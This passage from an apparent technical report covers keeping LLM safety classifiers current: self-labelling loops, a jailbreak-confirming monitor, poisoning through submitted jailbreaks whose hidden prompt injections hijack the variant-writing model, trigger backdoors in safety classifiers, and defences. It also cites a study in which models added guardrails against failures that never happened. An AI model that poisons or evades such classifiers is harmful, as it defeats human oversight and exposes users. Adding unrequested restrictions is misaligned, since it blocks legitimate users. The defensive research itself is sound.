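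The trained head was a small classifier on top of a language model whose weights stayed fixed. It reached 99.9% with human labels, so it had enough capacity for the task. A likely explanation for its failure with self-labels is that they already match the previous head's predictions, so training on them does little to correct its boundary. Updating the whole model can also change how it represents a prompt, which may bring a new variant closer to known attacks. TinyLlama, a smaller model trained with all its weights updated, improved from 93.5% to 94.6% with self-labels, but reached 99.7% with human labels.

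The comparison with the fixed detector is weak evidence because the researchers ran each of these tests only once. When they repeated the main experiment ten times, the fixed detector's score had a margin of error of two points, which is larger than any loss from self-labelling with weekly retraining. The result for one week of starting labels also reversed at a 0.3% false positive rate, where self-labelling detected 97.3% of attacks and the fixed detector detected 95.5%. The gap between self-labels and human labels is larger and more consistent. With one week of starting labels and weekly retraining, the self-trained detector missed about 12 times as many attacks as the one that used human labels.

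### How a wrong label grows over three rounds

The loop can entrench a mistake, as in this simplified example. Suppose a classifier scores each prompt by the share of similar training examples labelled unsafe, and blocks scores above 0.5. Attackers begin using a variant of role-play that resembles 100 stored examples, 40 labelled unsafe and 60 labelled harmless. The variant scores 0.40, so the classifier lets it through and labels it harmless. More people copy the variant each week.

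| After round | New attacks labelled harmless | Similar examples labelled unsafe | Score for the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 40 of 100 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 of 200 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 of 400 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 400 | 40 of 800 | 0.05 |

Self-labelling strengthens whichever verdict the classifier starts with. If 60 of the original 100 examples had been unsafe, the variant would have scored 0.60, and the same three rounds would have raised its score to 0.95.

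The error also becomes harder to find and fix. At the start, the score was close to the threshold, so a reviewer checking uncertain cases might have seen the variant. After round 3, the classifier rates the variant harmless with high confidence. Pushing the score above 0.5 would have taken 21 correctly labelled attacks before round 1, but would take 721 after round 3 unless the team also found and relabelled the 700 wrong examples.

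Malware researchers call this feedback self-poisoning, although it needs no attacker. *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that the errors can spread rapidly when drift is severe. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested four earlier self-training methods on five malware datasets. On one set of Android apps, three of the four had F1 scores between 34.0% and 41.2%, lower than the 44.9% of the best detector that was never retrained. On two other datasets, one self-training method flagged 91.8% of harmless Windows programs and missed 80% of malicious PDF files. Detectors that were never retrained missed less than 5% of those PDF files.

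Alam and colleagues' own method was more successful. It keeps the original human-labelled examples in every round and accepts a self-label only when the detector is confident enough. It sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files, and updates each one every month:

new threshold = *λ* × average confidence + (1 − *λ*) × old threshold

The weight *λ* controls how quickly the threshold moves. Malware changes faster than harmless software, so the detector becomes less confident about malware. A single fixed threshold could then reject many correct malware labels while still accepting labels for harmless software. On the Android apps, this method raised the best fixed detector's F1 score from 44.9% to 57.1%, about half the gain from retraining it on true labels. Jailbreaks may also change faster than ordinary requests, so separate thresholds could help a safety classifier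 too.

### A monitor that tests what a jailbreak does

Self-labelling doesn't help with an attack that the classifier can't recognise. Piet and colleagues tested their self-trained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. Both search for added text that makes a language model comply with a harmful request. The detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts that drew harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. If these prompts had appeared in a week's traffic, most would have entered the next training set labelled harmless.

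The researchers therefore built a separate monitor that tests a suspected jailbreak by its effect:

1. It checks the language model's answer with OpenAI's moderation tool, and continues only if the tool flags the answer as harmful.
2. A second language model separates the reusable jailbreak from the particular harmful request.
3. The monitor combines the jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model.
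4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

Using different harms helps rule out a false confirmation. The small model sometimes answers the original request again instead of the new one, and all ten answers then contain the same kind of harm.

The monitor caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks that drew harmful answers. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks. The self-trained detector caught more, but the monitor found about 43% of the attacks that the detector missed. Finding these depended on using a different tool for the monitor's first step. Piet and colleagues considered using the detector for that step, but the monitor would then have missed the same attacks.

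The monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, or 100,000 false alarms on 10 million harmless requests. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to show analysts possible new threats, not to label training data automatically. The monitor also misses any harmful answer that the moderation tool doesn't recognise, and jailbreaks written for a single request, because they stop working when the request changes.

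The results for self-labelling apply to a narrow setting. The dataset covers reusable jailbreaks that people wrote and sent in a single message, and the researchers assume that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could change a jailbreak just enough to score below the threshold, and the classifier would then label it harmless in the next round of training. Self-labelling also depends on the researchers' assumption that labels stay fixed. When Anthropic relaxed its biology rules, self-labelling would have kept training the classifier on the old ones.

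### Updates for failures that never happened

Automated updates can also go wrong by addressing a problem that does not exist. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose protections for an agent playing a simple board game. They told the models to expect failing games, but every move was legal. One available protection blocked a kind of illegal move that could not occur in those games.

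In 60 runs on games with no unusual pattern, the models never chose this protection. When some games happened to use the same square twice, the models chose it in 15 of 60 runs and often described the repeated moves as a rule violation. One of the five models accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. The error disappeared when the researchers either stopped telling the models that the games had failed or told them that the list of rules was complete.

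Even with neutral instructions, models that made repeated updates sometimes added the needless protection. In a loop that accepted any protection that didn't make the results worse, and never removed one, 11 of 60 runs included it after four rounds. When the loop instead accepted a protection only if it would fix a confirmed failure, none of the 60 runs included the needless one, and all 60 still adopted the protections they needed.

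In this toy problem, the extra protection had no effect because there were no illegal moves to block. In a safety classifier, a needless rule could block real users. For example, if Lattice's broad safety check wrongly flags a conversation, the system may write a rule against something harmless. A test set with few similar harmless requests might not reveal the mistake.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that does more to separate finding a problem from changing the policy. New attacks, drift and confirmed errors can start an investigation, but none automatically changes the active policy. The component that proposes a change can't edit the labels or approve its own proposal, and the system tests each proposal on examples held out from the search for changes.

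### Labels from random audits

To break this feedback loop, an operator needs some labels that don't depend on the classifier's verdicts. *MORPH* (2024) found that adding some human-labelled samples reduced self-poisoning in malware detectors. An operator can get such labels from a random audit, in which people label a random sample of all traffic, blocked or not.

The audit sample has to include requests that the classifier allowed with high confidence. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), methods that correct for biased samples commonly assume that every case has some chance of being labelled. An audit limited to uncertain requests would break this assumption and, after round 3, miss the variant in the example above.

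Random audits are good at finding false alarms. In the example from the first section, a classifier blocks 10,950 requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmless. A random sample of 200 blocked requests would contain about 183 harmless ones, so reviewers could discover the problem in an afternoon.

Missed attacks are much harder to find this way. The same classifier lets through 50 unsafe requests a day among about 10 million harmless ones, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 allowed requests, on average, to find one. If they read 1,000 and find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, or about 30,000 missed attacks a day.

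Operators can improve their chances of finding missed attacks by sampling some groups of requests more heavily and recording each group's sampling rate. Suppose a separate check marks 10,000 allowed requests as suspicious, and reviewers read a random tenth of them. If they find 4 attacks, the best estimate for the whole group is 40. Operators still need a smaller random sample of the remaining traffic, because the separate check misses some attacks too.

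Persona Guardrail follows a similar principle. A stronger model labels production examples without seeing the guardrail's decision. The system then sends every disagreement and a sample of the agreements for an independent decision on the right label. It includes agreements because both models may make the same mistake. The system also limits how many examples can come from one source, so a single heavy user can't dominate the sample.

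Audits are more useful if the operator knows when to increase them. The block rate is a poor signal, because a missed attack looks like ordinary allowed traffic. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes on a classifier's internal activations to estimate whether each verdict was wrong. A sustained rise in likely errors triggers an audit of freshly labelled cases, and the operator uses those cases to retrain the probes. The system fine-tunes the classifier itself only if retraining the probes fails.

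They tested the method by adding, one at a time, ten harm categories that the probes had not been trained on. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, and updating the probes restored performance in 79 of them within the labelling budget. But at the median first alarm, the new category already made up 11.5% of traffic. A rare attack would stay far below that level, so such alarms can't replace routine audits.

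### Labels from appeals

Users who appeal a block they think was wrong can supply labels that the operator would otherwise have to search for. Appeals are not a random sample, because only people who notice a block and care enough to complain will file one. They also mostly concern harmless questions that were blocked, since someone whose jailbreak worked has no reason to report it. A team that retrained only on successful appeals would teach the classifier to allow more and more.

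Business customers can help with harmful requests that the guardrail misses, since they want it to catch such requests from their own users. Ming and colleagues say that Sangfor learns about missing harm categories mainly from these customers.

*LiSA* (2026) describes a way to learn from sparse, irregular and sometimes wrong user reports without retraining the original guardrail. The system periodically turns the reports into a stored set of policies. It applies a broad policy only when enough evidence supports it, and uses narrower ones where similar requests have received conflicting labels. One mistaken appeal is therefore less likely to change the verdict on a whole subject. Coordinated false appeals, like those in the first section's poisoning example, are harder to handle.

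## Poisoning through submitted attacks and reports

An operator that trains on appeals, bug reports or public posts lets strangers write part of its training data. Most of these people are honest, and the classifier needs their examples. But an attacker can use the same channels to train the next version to make mistakes of the attacker's choosing, without breaking into the operator's systems.

### What an outsider can influence

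An outsider who submits an attack or report usually controls its text, but the operator assigns the label. The label is still easy to predict because it tends to depend on the channel through which the text was submitted.

| Channel | What the outsider controls | Usual label | Likely error if the example is planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted jailbreak | The whole prompt | Unsafe | Harmless requests blocked |
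| Abuse report | Which content the operator looks at | Unsafe | Harmless requests blocked |
| Appeal against a block | The blocked prompt and the complaint | Safe | Harmful requests let through |
| Public forum post | The text, and sometimes the votes that make it prominent | Unsafe, if the operator collects it as a jailbreak | Harmless requests blocked |

An attacker may want to block harmless users to hurt a competitor. If a classifier learns to flag every prompt that mentions a rival's product, people can no longer ask the chatbot about it. The attacker may also hope the operator responds to the false alarms by raising the threshold, which would let more unsafe requests through.

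Other attackers want their own harmful requests to get through, as with the false complaints that all contain the same rare phrase. This kind of damage is harder to notice because the people who benefit from it don't report it.

### What happened to spam filters

Both kinds of attack are older than chatbots. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper assumed that the owner regularly retrained the filter on incoming mail and correctly labelled every attack message as spam. The attacker could choose only the words in those messages.

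SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

score = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate ones. Suppose "invoice" appears in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.17, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. If 101 new spam messages all contain the word, it appears in 111 of 5,101, and its score rises to 0.69. Now it counts as a sign of spam.

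Nelson and colleagues did this to tens of thousands of ordinary words at once. When they added 101 attack messages to 10,000 others, about 1% of the total, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attacker's influence because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as much text as the rest of the training set.

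In a narrower attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The researchers tested this on 20 messages, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification of it 60% of the time.

Large email services have faced the opposite attack, in which spammers try to make the filter more lenient. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups reporting huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, doesn't say how much effect the attempts had, but they show that attackers will do this against a real product.

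### How 18 submissions became 1% of the training data

Proliferation, in which a language model writes many variants of each observed jailbreak, increases the influence of an attacker's text. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage an outsider could do through Rapid Response, Peng and colleagues' proliferation method.

In this threat model, the attacker can submit jailbreaks and word them freely, but a separate model checks that each one is still a harmful request with its original goal. The attacker can't change labels or harmless training examples.

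The operator in the experiment had 900 jailbreaks, 300 from each of three attack methods. Google's Gemini models turned them into about 3,000 variants. The researchers added 3,000 harmless WildChat prompts and fine-tuned Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on all 6,000 examples.

The attacker planted 18 of the 900 jailbreaks. Each contained a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants, which then wrote harmless prompts instead of attacks. These entered the training set labelled unsafe, like everything else from that step. At 3.3 variants each, the 18 submissions produced about 60 examples, or 1% of the training set. (This is an upper limit, because the injection didn't always work.)

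More generally, if *p* of the *R* accepted submissions are planted and the model writes the same number of variants of each, then

poisoned share = (*p* / *R*) × (generated attacks / all training examples)

In this case, that is 18/900 × 3,000/6,000 = 1%. The number of variants per submission cancels out when the operator has decided in advance how many attacks to generate. The poisoned fraction then depends on the share of submissions that the attacker controls, so an update based on few submissions is the easiest to poison. If an operator had only 30 examples of a new jailbreak and an attacker had planted one of them, 1.7% of a balanced training set could be poisoned.

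Huang and colleagues also say that one submission can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples. In their experiment, one submission became about three examples, but hundreds are possible in a setup like Peng and colleagues' smallest test, where the model made 1,000 attempts from a single observed jailbreak.

### False alarms in one format or subject

The 1% was enough to make the classifier flag nearly every harmless prompt of the kind the attacker chose. The table shows five of the attacks.

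| Target | Harmless prompts flagged on the target | Harmless prompts flagged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23% in four other formats |
| JSON, a format for structured data | 100% | 0.1% to 7.7% in four other formats |
| HTML, the code used for web pages | 100% | 0% to 0.3% in four other formats |
| Professional law | 98% | 4.7% on other subjects, averaged over five such attacks |
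| Coding tasks | 100% | 0% on everyday chat |

Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of the exam questions used in the format and subject tests. The attack worked less well on some subjects than on others, reaching 96% for econometrics but only 47% for high school biology. The format attacks also worked on GPQA questions, which the attacker hadn't used, so the classifier had learned to react to the format itself.

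An overall false positive rate can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a team tests each new version on 10,000 harmless prompts, 20 of them about law. The old version flags 10 prompts, none about law. A poisoned version flags the same 10 and all 20 law questions, so the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The team might accept this as a normal side effect of training on a new attack, even though lawyers can no longer use the service for legal questions. If the test contains no law questions, the rate doesn't change.

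The coding attack would be especially easy to miss because a test made of everyday chat would not detect it. The law attack might be easier to catch than Huang and colleagues suggest. Its 4.7% average on other subjects is low compared with 98%, but it is about 90 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's newer system flags, so a test with a wide range of exam questions would probably reveal the attack.

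Attacks on general conversation were much less stealthy. With 5% of the data poisoned, the classifier flagged 39% to 50% of ordinary prompts in four collections, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning, so a competent team would not release it.

The study also produced poisoned classifiers that missed harmful requests they should have caught.

Huang and colleagues ran these attacks on their own copy of Rapid Response, and before publishing they told those they thought might be affected. Anthropic's production system may have checks that the copy lacks. The experiment also covers only one update, so it doesn't show how long the damage would last as the operator added clean data in later updates.

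### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

The poisoning rate is the wrong thing to measure for some attacks, although a rate of 1% sounds hard for an attacker to achieve when a training set contains hundreds of thousands of examples.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked on every size of model with 250, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

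Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught a chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on safety classifiers instead of language models. The classifiers detect requests for help with biological weapons and other biological harms. About 32 poisoned examples created a reliable backdoor whether the training set had 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, so reducing the poisoned share from 0.4% to 0.1% did not protect the classifier. One of Anthropic's internal classifiers let through 67 of 100 harmful test prompts containing the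 trigger after training on 32 poisoned examples, and all 100 after training on 128. The poisoned classifiers caught other attacks about as well as before, so red-teamers might not have noticed the backdoor.

Bowers and colleagues assume an insider who can add mislabelled examples directly, perhaps an employee or an AI system working on the training data. An outsider has to get text past the operator's checks and doesn't choose the label, so the number 32 doesn't measure how many submissions an outsider would need.

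The share of poisoned examples probably matters so little because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to make the classifier unlearn it.

The share of poisoned examples may matter more when an attacker wants to block a whole subject, because clean data can contradict the poison. If a training set contains 60 harmless law questions labelled unsafe and 600 labelled safe, the classifier can't learn that all legal questions are dangerous without getting most of those examples wrong. Huang and colleagues always used 6,000 examples, so their results don't settle this. Bowers and colleagues found some support for the idea, since the attack needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32 when the training set also contained correctly labelled examples that resembled the poisoned ones.

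Small numbers also make poison hard to find by random checks. If 32 of 33,000 examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads a random 1%, the chance of seeing even one is

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%

If the reviewer reads 10%, the chance is about 97%. But that means reading 3,300 examples, and the reviewer still has to recognise the bad one.

### Screening submissions before they spread

Huang and colleagues tested two defences against their own attacks. In one, a language model inspected each submission for hidden instructions before proliferation. It missed 10.3% of poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. It did worse against some attacks, missing 24.1% of the submissions used to block coding tasks.

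At the average miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 past the screen. That is a real obstacle if the operator notices that one person has sent 175 suspicious jailbreaks, but less of one if the attacker can keep trying without consequences.

The researchers also tried removing the hidden instruction and keeping the rest of the submission. In cases where the screen had correctly found an injection, this deleted the whole submission 35% of the time and left traces of the injection 56% of the time. It would be safer to discard a flagged submission and look for a clean example of the same jailbreak.

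In the other defence, Huang and colleagues replaced the model that writes the variants with Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. Meta SecAlign did not follow the hidden instruction, and the share of harmless law questions that the classifier flagged fell from 98% to 0%.

This is a very good result, but it covers only the law attack, and the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. Huang and colleagues cite other studies in which adaptive attacks beat SecAlign and several detectors. They also suspect that a specialised model would write worse variants than a frontier model, in which case the classifier might learn less about real jailbreaks.

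A more direct check is to examine the variants themselves. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier paper on Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues (2025) advised developers to filter out off-topic generated text and to confirm that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from a model without safety training. An ordinary law question would fail that test, however the attacker got it into the data. The advice was meant to improve data quality, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it against poisoning, but it seems well suited to stopping their attacks on harmless users.

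### Source records, caps and human checks

Researchers have tested most other defences on spam filters or image classifiers, if at all.

| Defence | Evidence against poisoning |
|---|---|
| Screening submissions | Tested on a safety classifier, with fixed attacks |
| Injection-resistant variant writer | Tested on a safety classifier, with one fixed attack |
| Source records | No direct test |
| Caps on each source | Recommended from experience at Google, without measurements |
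| Human confirmation | In use at Sangfor, without a published poisoning test |
| Rejecting data that worsens results | Small test on a spam filter |
| Voting among separately trained models | Tested on images and on a text spam filter |
| Removal and retraining | Tested on images |

Source records make several of the other defences possible. For each training example, the operator stores the account or website it came from, the original submission, the model that wrote the variant, the label and who assigned it. If someone later finds a planted jailbreak, the team can look up all its variants and every classifier version that trained on them. Records don't stop a poisoned example from entering, and an insider might falsify them. Bowers and colleagues suggest restricting access to the training data and reviewing changes to it, but left testing of data reviews to future work.

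The operator can use those records to limit each source's influence. Bursztein recommends either capping the number of examples a user can contribute or giving each further report less weight. For example, a user's first report might count as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, so that a thousand reports from one user would count as only about 7.5. A cap should also count the variants generated by proliferation, because one submission can become many examples.

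Attackers can get around caps by using more accounts. Bursztein says that such limits have helped create busy black markets in accounts and IP addresses. Since a few dozen examples may be enough to poison a classifier, an operator can't rely on a cap alone. It could also require reports from several independent sources before training on a new attack, although people who independently find the same jailbreak don't always word it similarly.

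Human confirmation can catch a planted example that automated checks miss, and Sangfor already has a person confirm each new threat. But the reviewer has to read a sample of the variants as well as test the submission. In Huang and colleagues' attack, the submission was a working jailbreak, so a reviewer who only tested it would have approved it. In the law attack, even a small sample of the variants from each submission would have contained questions about contracts and court procedure that were obviously not attacks.

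An appeal should also be treated as a claim rather than a label. Bursztein advises against letting user feedback trigger penalties directly, and the same reasoning applies to feeding it directly into training. An appeal can start a review, but someone should judge the prompt independently of the appeal before it is used as an example of safe text.

### Rejecting data that makes results worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which measures what each new example does to the filter:

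1. Draw a small random training set and a separate validation set from mail the filter already has.
2. Train one filter with the new message and one without it.
3. Compare their mistakes on the validation set.
4. Repeat with new random sets, and discard the message if it makes the results much worse on average.

The experiment used 20 training messages, 50 validation messages and five repetitions. Each of the broad attack messages reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these numbers caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

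But the method couldn't tell the narrow attack messages from ordinary spam. A narrow attack makes the filter misclassify an email that hasn't arrived yet, so the validation set may contain nothing like it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes defence against such targeted attacks as a persistent problem. It also notes that detectors that look for unusual training examples have trouble with subtler poison, which closely resembles real data.

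A safety classifier has the same weakness. The test could catch poison that makes the classifier block law questions if the validation set contains harmless law questions, but would probably miss it otherwise. Operators can't include every subject, but they can include the ones their customers depend on.

Training a guard model with billions of parameters twice for every submission would take too much compute. An operator could test a batch from one source at a time, or use a small classifier in place of the guard model. Nobody seems to have shown how well either shortcut works on jailbreak data.

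Adjusting the threshold takes less work but doesn't remove the damage. When Nelson and colleagues reset the spam filter's thresholds after an attack, legitimate mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but the filter marked nearly all real spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data.

### Voting among separately trained models

One defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data so that each example can influence only one of many models:

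1. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of *k* groups, based only on the example itself.
2. Developers train a separate classifier on each group.
3. All *k* classifiers judge each new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

If an attacker adds one example, it changes one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose a label wins by *n₁* votes to *n₂*. The verdict can't change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

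⌊(*n₁* − *n₂* − *τ*) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down and *τ* is 1 if a tie would go to the losing label, and 0 if not. With 100 classifiers and a vote of 80 to 20 for "unsafe", the verdict is safe from any 29 poisoned examples, or 30 if ties count as unsafe. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers hidden triggers that wouldn't fool a classifier trained on clean data.

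How much poison the method tolerates depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct label for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, they could do so against only nine.

In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) tested the method on text classifiers, including a spam classifier trained on emails from Enron. Without a defence, 99.9% of attacks succeeded. With 100 voting models, about 13% succeeded, but accuracy on ordinary email fell from 99.4% to about 95.5%. With five models, accuracy was higher, but at least 60% of attacks still succeeded.

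That loss of accuracy would be a serious problem for a guardrail. If harmless and unsafe emails were equally common in the test, and a quarter of the four-point loss came from new false alarms, the false positive rate would rise by about two percentage points. A guardrail that receives 10 million harmless requests a day would then block 200,000 more of them. The operator would also have to run 100 models on each request. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports poor accuracy on clean text for TextGuard, another defence with a guarantee. TextGuard splits up the words of each text, which damages its grammar and meaning.

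If the rule assigns each variant generated by proliferation separately, the variants of one planted jailbreak can end up in several groups and change several votes. Developers could avoid this by keeping all the variants of a submission in the same group. Eighteen planted submissions could then change at most 18 votes, however many variants the model wrote. The models would also have to start from a clean base, because poison in a shared starting model could affect every vote.

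### Removing poison after training

When a team discovers poison in a released classifier, it can respond in this order:

1. Return to a version that never trained on the poisoned examples, if one exists.
2. Use the source records to find the planted submission, its variants and everything else from the same source.
3. Search the rest of the data for similar examples from other sources.
4. Delete what it finds and retrain from a clean base model.
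5. Test the new version on the inputs that the poison affected.

The third step is easy to skip and may be the most important. *Potion* (2024) explains that even full retraining fails if some of the poison goes undiscovered, because the new model relearns the trigger from what is left. If an attacker planted 320 examples and the team found 90% of them, 32 would remain, about as many as Bowers and colleagues needed to create a backdoor.

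Some researchers try to avoid retraining through unlearning, which changes the trained model directly to remove the effect of chosen examples. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on an image classifier, assuming that the owner had already found all the poisoned examples. The results varied greatly with the type of attack. One method failed to preserve the classifier's accuracy when the number of examples to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. For a guard model that takes six hours to train, retraining is safer.

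### Whether a classifier can be fast, general and hard to poison

Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid response system can't simultaneously adapt quickly to new threats, generalise well enough to stay useful, and resist manipulated training data.

There are good reasons to think that updating a classifier quickly conflicts with protecting it from poisoning. An operator that waits for 900 submissions dilutes a planted one far more than an operator that trains on the first 30. Generalisation also helps the attacker, because a classifier can apply what it learned from 60 poisoned examples to law questions it has never seen.

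But they don't prove that all three are impossible together, and one of their results counts against that claim. With SecAlign, the process stayed automatic and the law attack failed completely. A better attack might have succeeded, but that would show a weakness in SecAlign rather than a limit on every possible system.

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, no defence can reliably tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of size *N*. They prove this for several simplified classification problems, but not in general.

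Voting among models trained on separate groups of examples shows where the ratio comes from. If a task takes 500 examples to learn, developers can split 6,000 examples into 12 groups and train a useful model on each. An attacker who plants one example in each of six groups can turn a unanimous vote into a tie. If each model needed only 100 examples, there would be 60 models, and the attacker would have to plant 30 examples to force a tie.

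If the conjecture is right, a classifier that can learn from fewer examples (a smaller *n*) can also tolerate more poison. Wang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. By making each voting model learn more from its share of the data, they doubled the guaranteed tolerance on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without losing accuracy.

The conflict between updating quickly and resisting poisoning is harder to avoid, because a quick update usually has few fresh examples. Even so, the added delay can be modest. Sangfor's human check takes about two hours of a process that lasts 16 to 24 hours. An operator in a greater hurry could block a new jailbreak with a temporary rule and retrain after someone has checked the examples.

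## Regression suites and the decision to release

After training a candidate version, developers must decide whether to release it. They need a regression suite, a maintained set of tests that every new version must pass, and a release gate, the rule for deciding from the results whether to release, repair or reject the version. They cannot rely on the previous version's results. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that a safety evaluation describes one fixed model and stays valid only until the next update.

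### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The negative flip rate measures how much an update breaks:

*NFR* = (inputs the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test inputs)

Two versions of a classifier can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose both are 99% accurate on 10,000 inputs, so each makes 100 mistakes. If they make the same 100 mistakes, the negative flip rate is zero. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 200 inputs, or 2%. The new version is wrong on 100 of those where the old one was right, so the negative flip rate is 1%.

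Two versions of a classifier can make very different errors even without new data. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images.

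Better models also break things. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within model families such as Llama and Qwen, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one set of short programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296, and each update broke 17 to 40 of those. (Sheng and Lu divide flips by the inputs the old model got right, not by all inputs, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Yan and colleagues'.)

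For a safety classifier, the team should count newly missed attacks and newly blocked customers separately. These two kinds of flip cause different harms, and a single rate doesn't show which one the update caused.

### Training the new version to keep old right answers

Developers can reduce flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, but ordinary imitation also copies the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, gives more weight to agreement where the old model was right. It adds this penalty to the loss:

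sum over examples *x* of [*α* + *β* · *c(x)*] · ½‖*h*(new, *x*) − *h*(old, *x*)‖²

Here *h* is a model's list of raw scores, and *c(x)* is 1 if the old model classified *x* correctly and 0 otherwise. The weight *α* applies to every example, and *β* applies only to those the old model got right.

Focal distillation cut the negative flip rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. The simpler approach of giving extra weight to the examples the old model got right reduced flips a little on ImageNet but raised them from 7.77% to 11.07% on a collection of wildlife photographs. Averaging many separately trained models did better than focal distillation, with a flip rate of 1.70% on ImageNet, but the averaged model had about 16 times as many parameters.

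Researchers have since tried several other methods. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) addresses flips that appear after retraining on a larger dataset by mixing the old model's weights with the new one's. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that limits the flip rate, possibly to zero, and approximates that limit with a distillation penalty. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to keep old categories a safe distance from the decision boundary when developers add new ones. According to the paper, the model may then learn the new categories less well, which would be a drawback for a guardrail that urgently needs to learn about gambling.

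Reducing flips can do much more harm when someone is attacking the classifier. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) applied focal distillation to ten updates of image classifiers built to resist small malicious alterations. Flips on ordinary images fell by 1.6 percentage points on average, but the error rate under attack rose by 15 points, and in the worst case it rose from about 41% to 84%. Their own method, which applies the penalty to altered images as well, kept the average error under attack within 0.3 points of simply switching to the new model, but it barely reduced the number of images that became newly vulnerable.

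A team could instead keep the old version running. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of requests most likely to have flipped back to the old language model. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model also undid some of the new one's improvements. With a safety classifier, the team could block anything that either version flags. The combined system would still catch everything the old version caught, but it would keep the old false alarms and add the new ones. If each version flags 0.1% of harmless requests, together they could flag up to 0.2%.

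### What the suite should contain

None of these methods prevents every flip, so the team still has to look for any that remain. Each part of the suite should cover a different way an update can fail.

| Part of the suite | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every past attack class | Forgetting |
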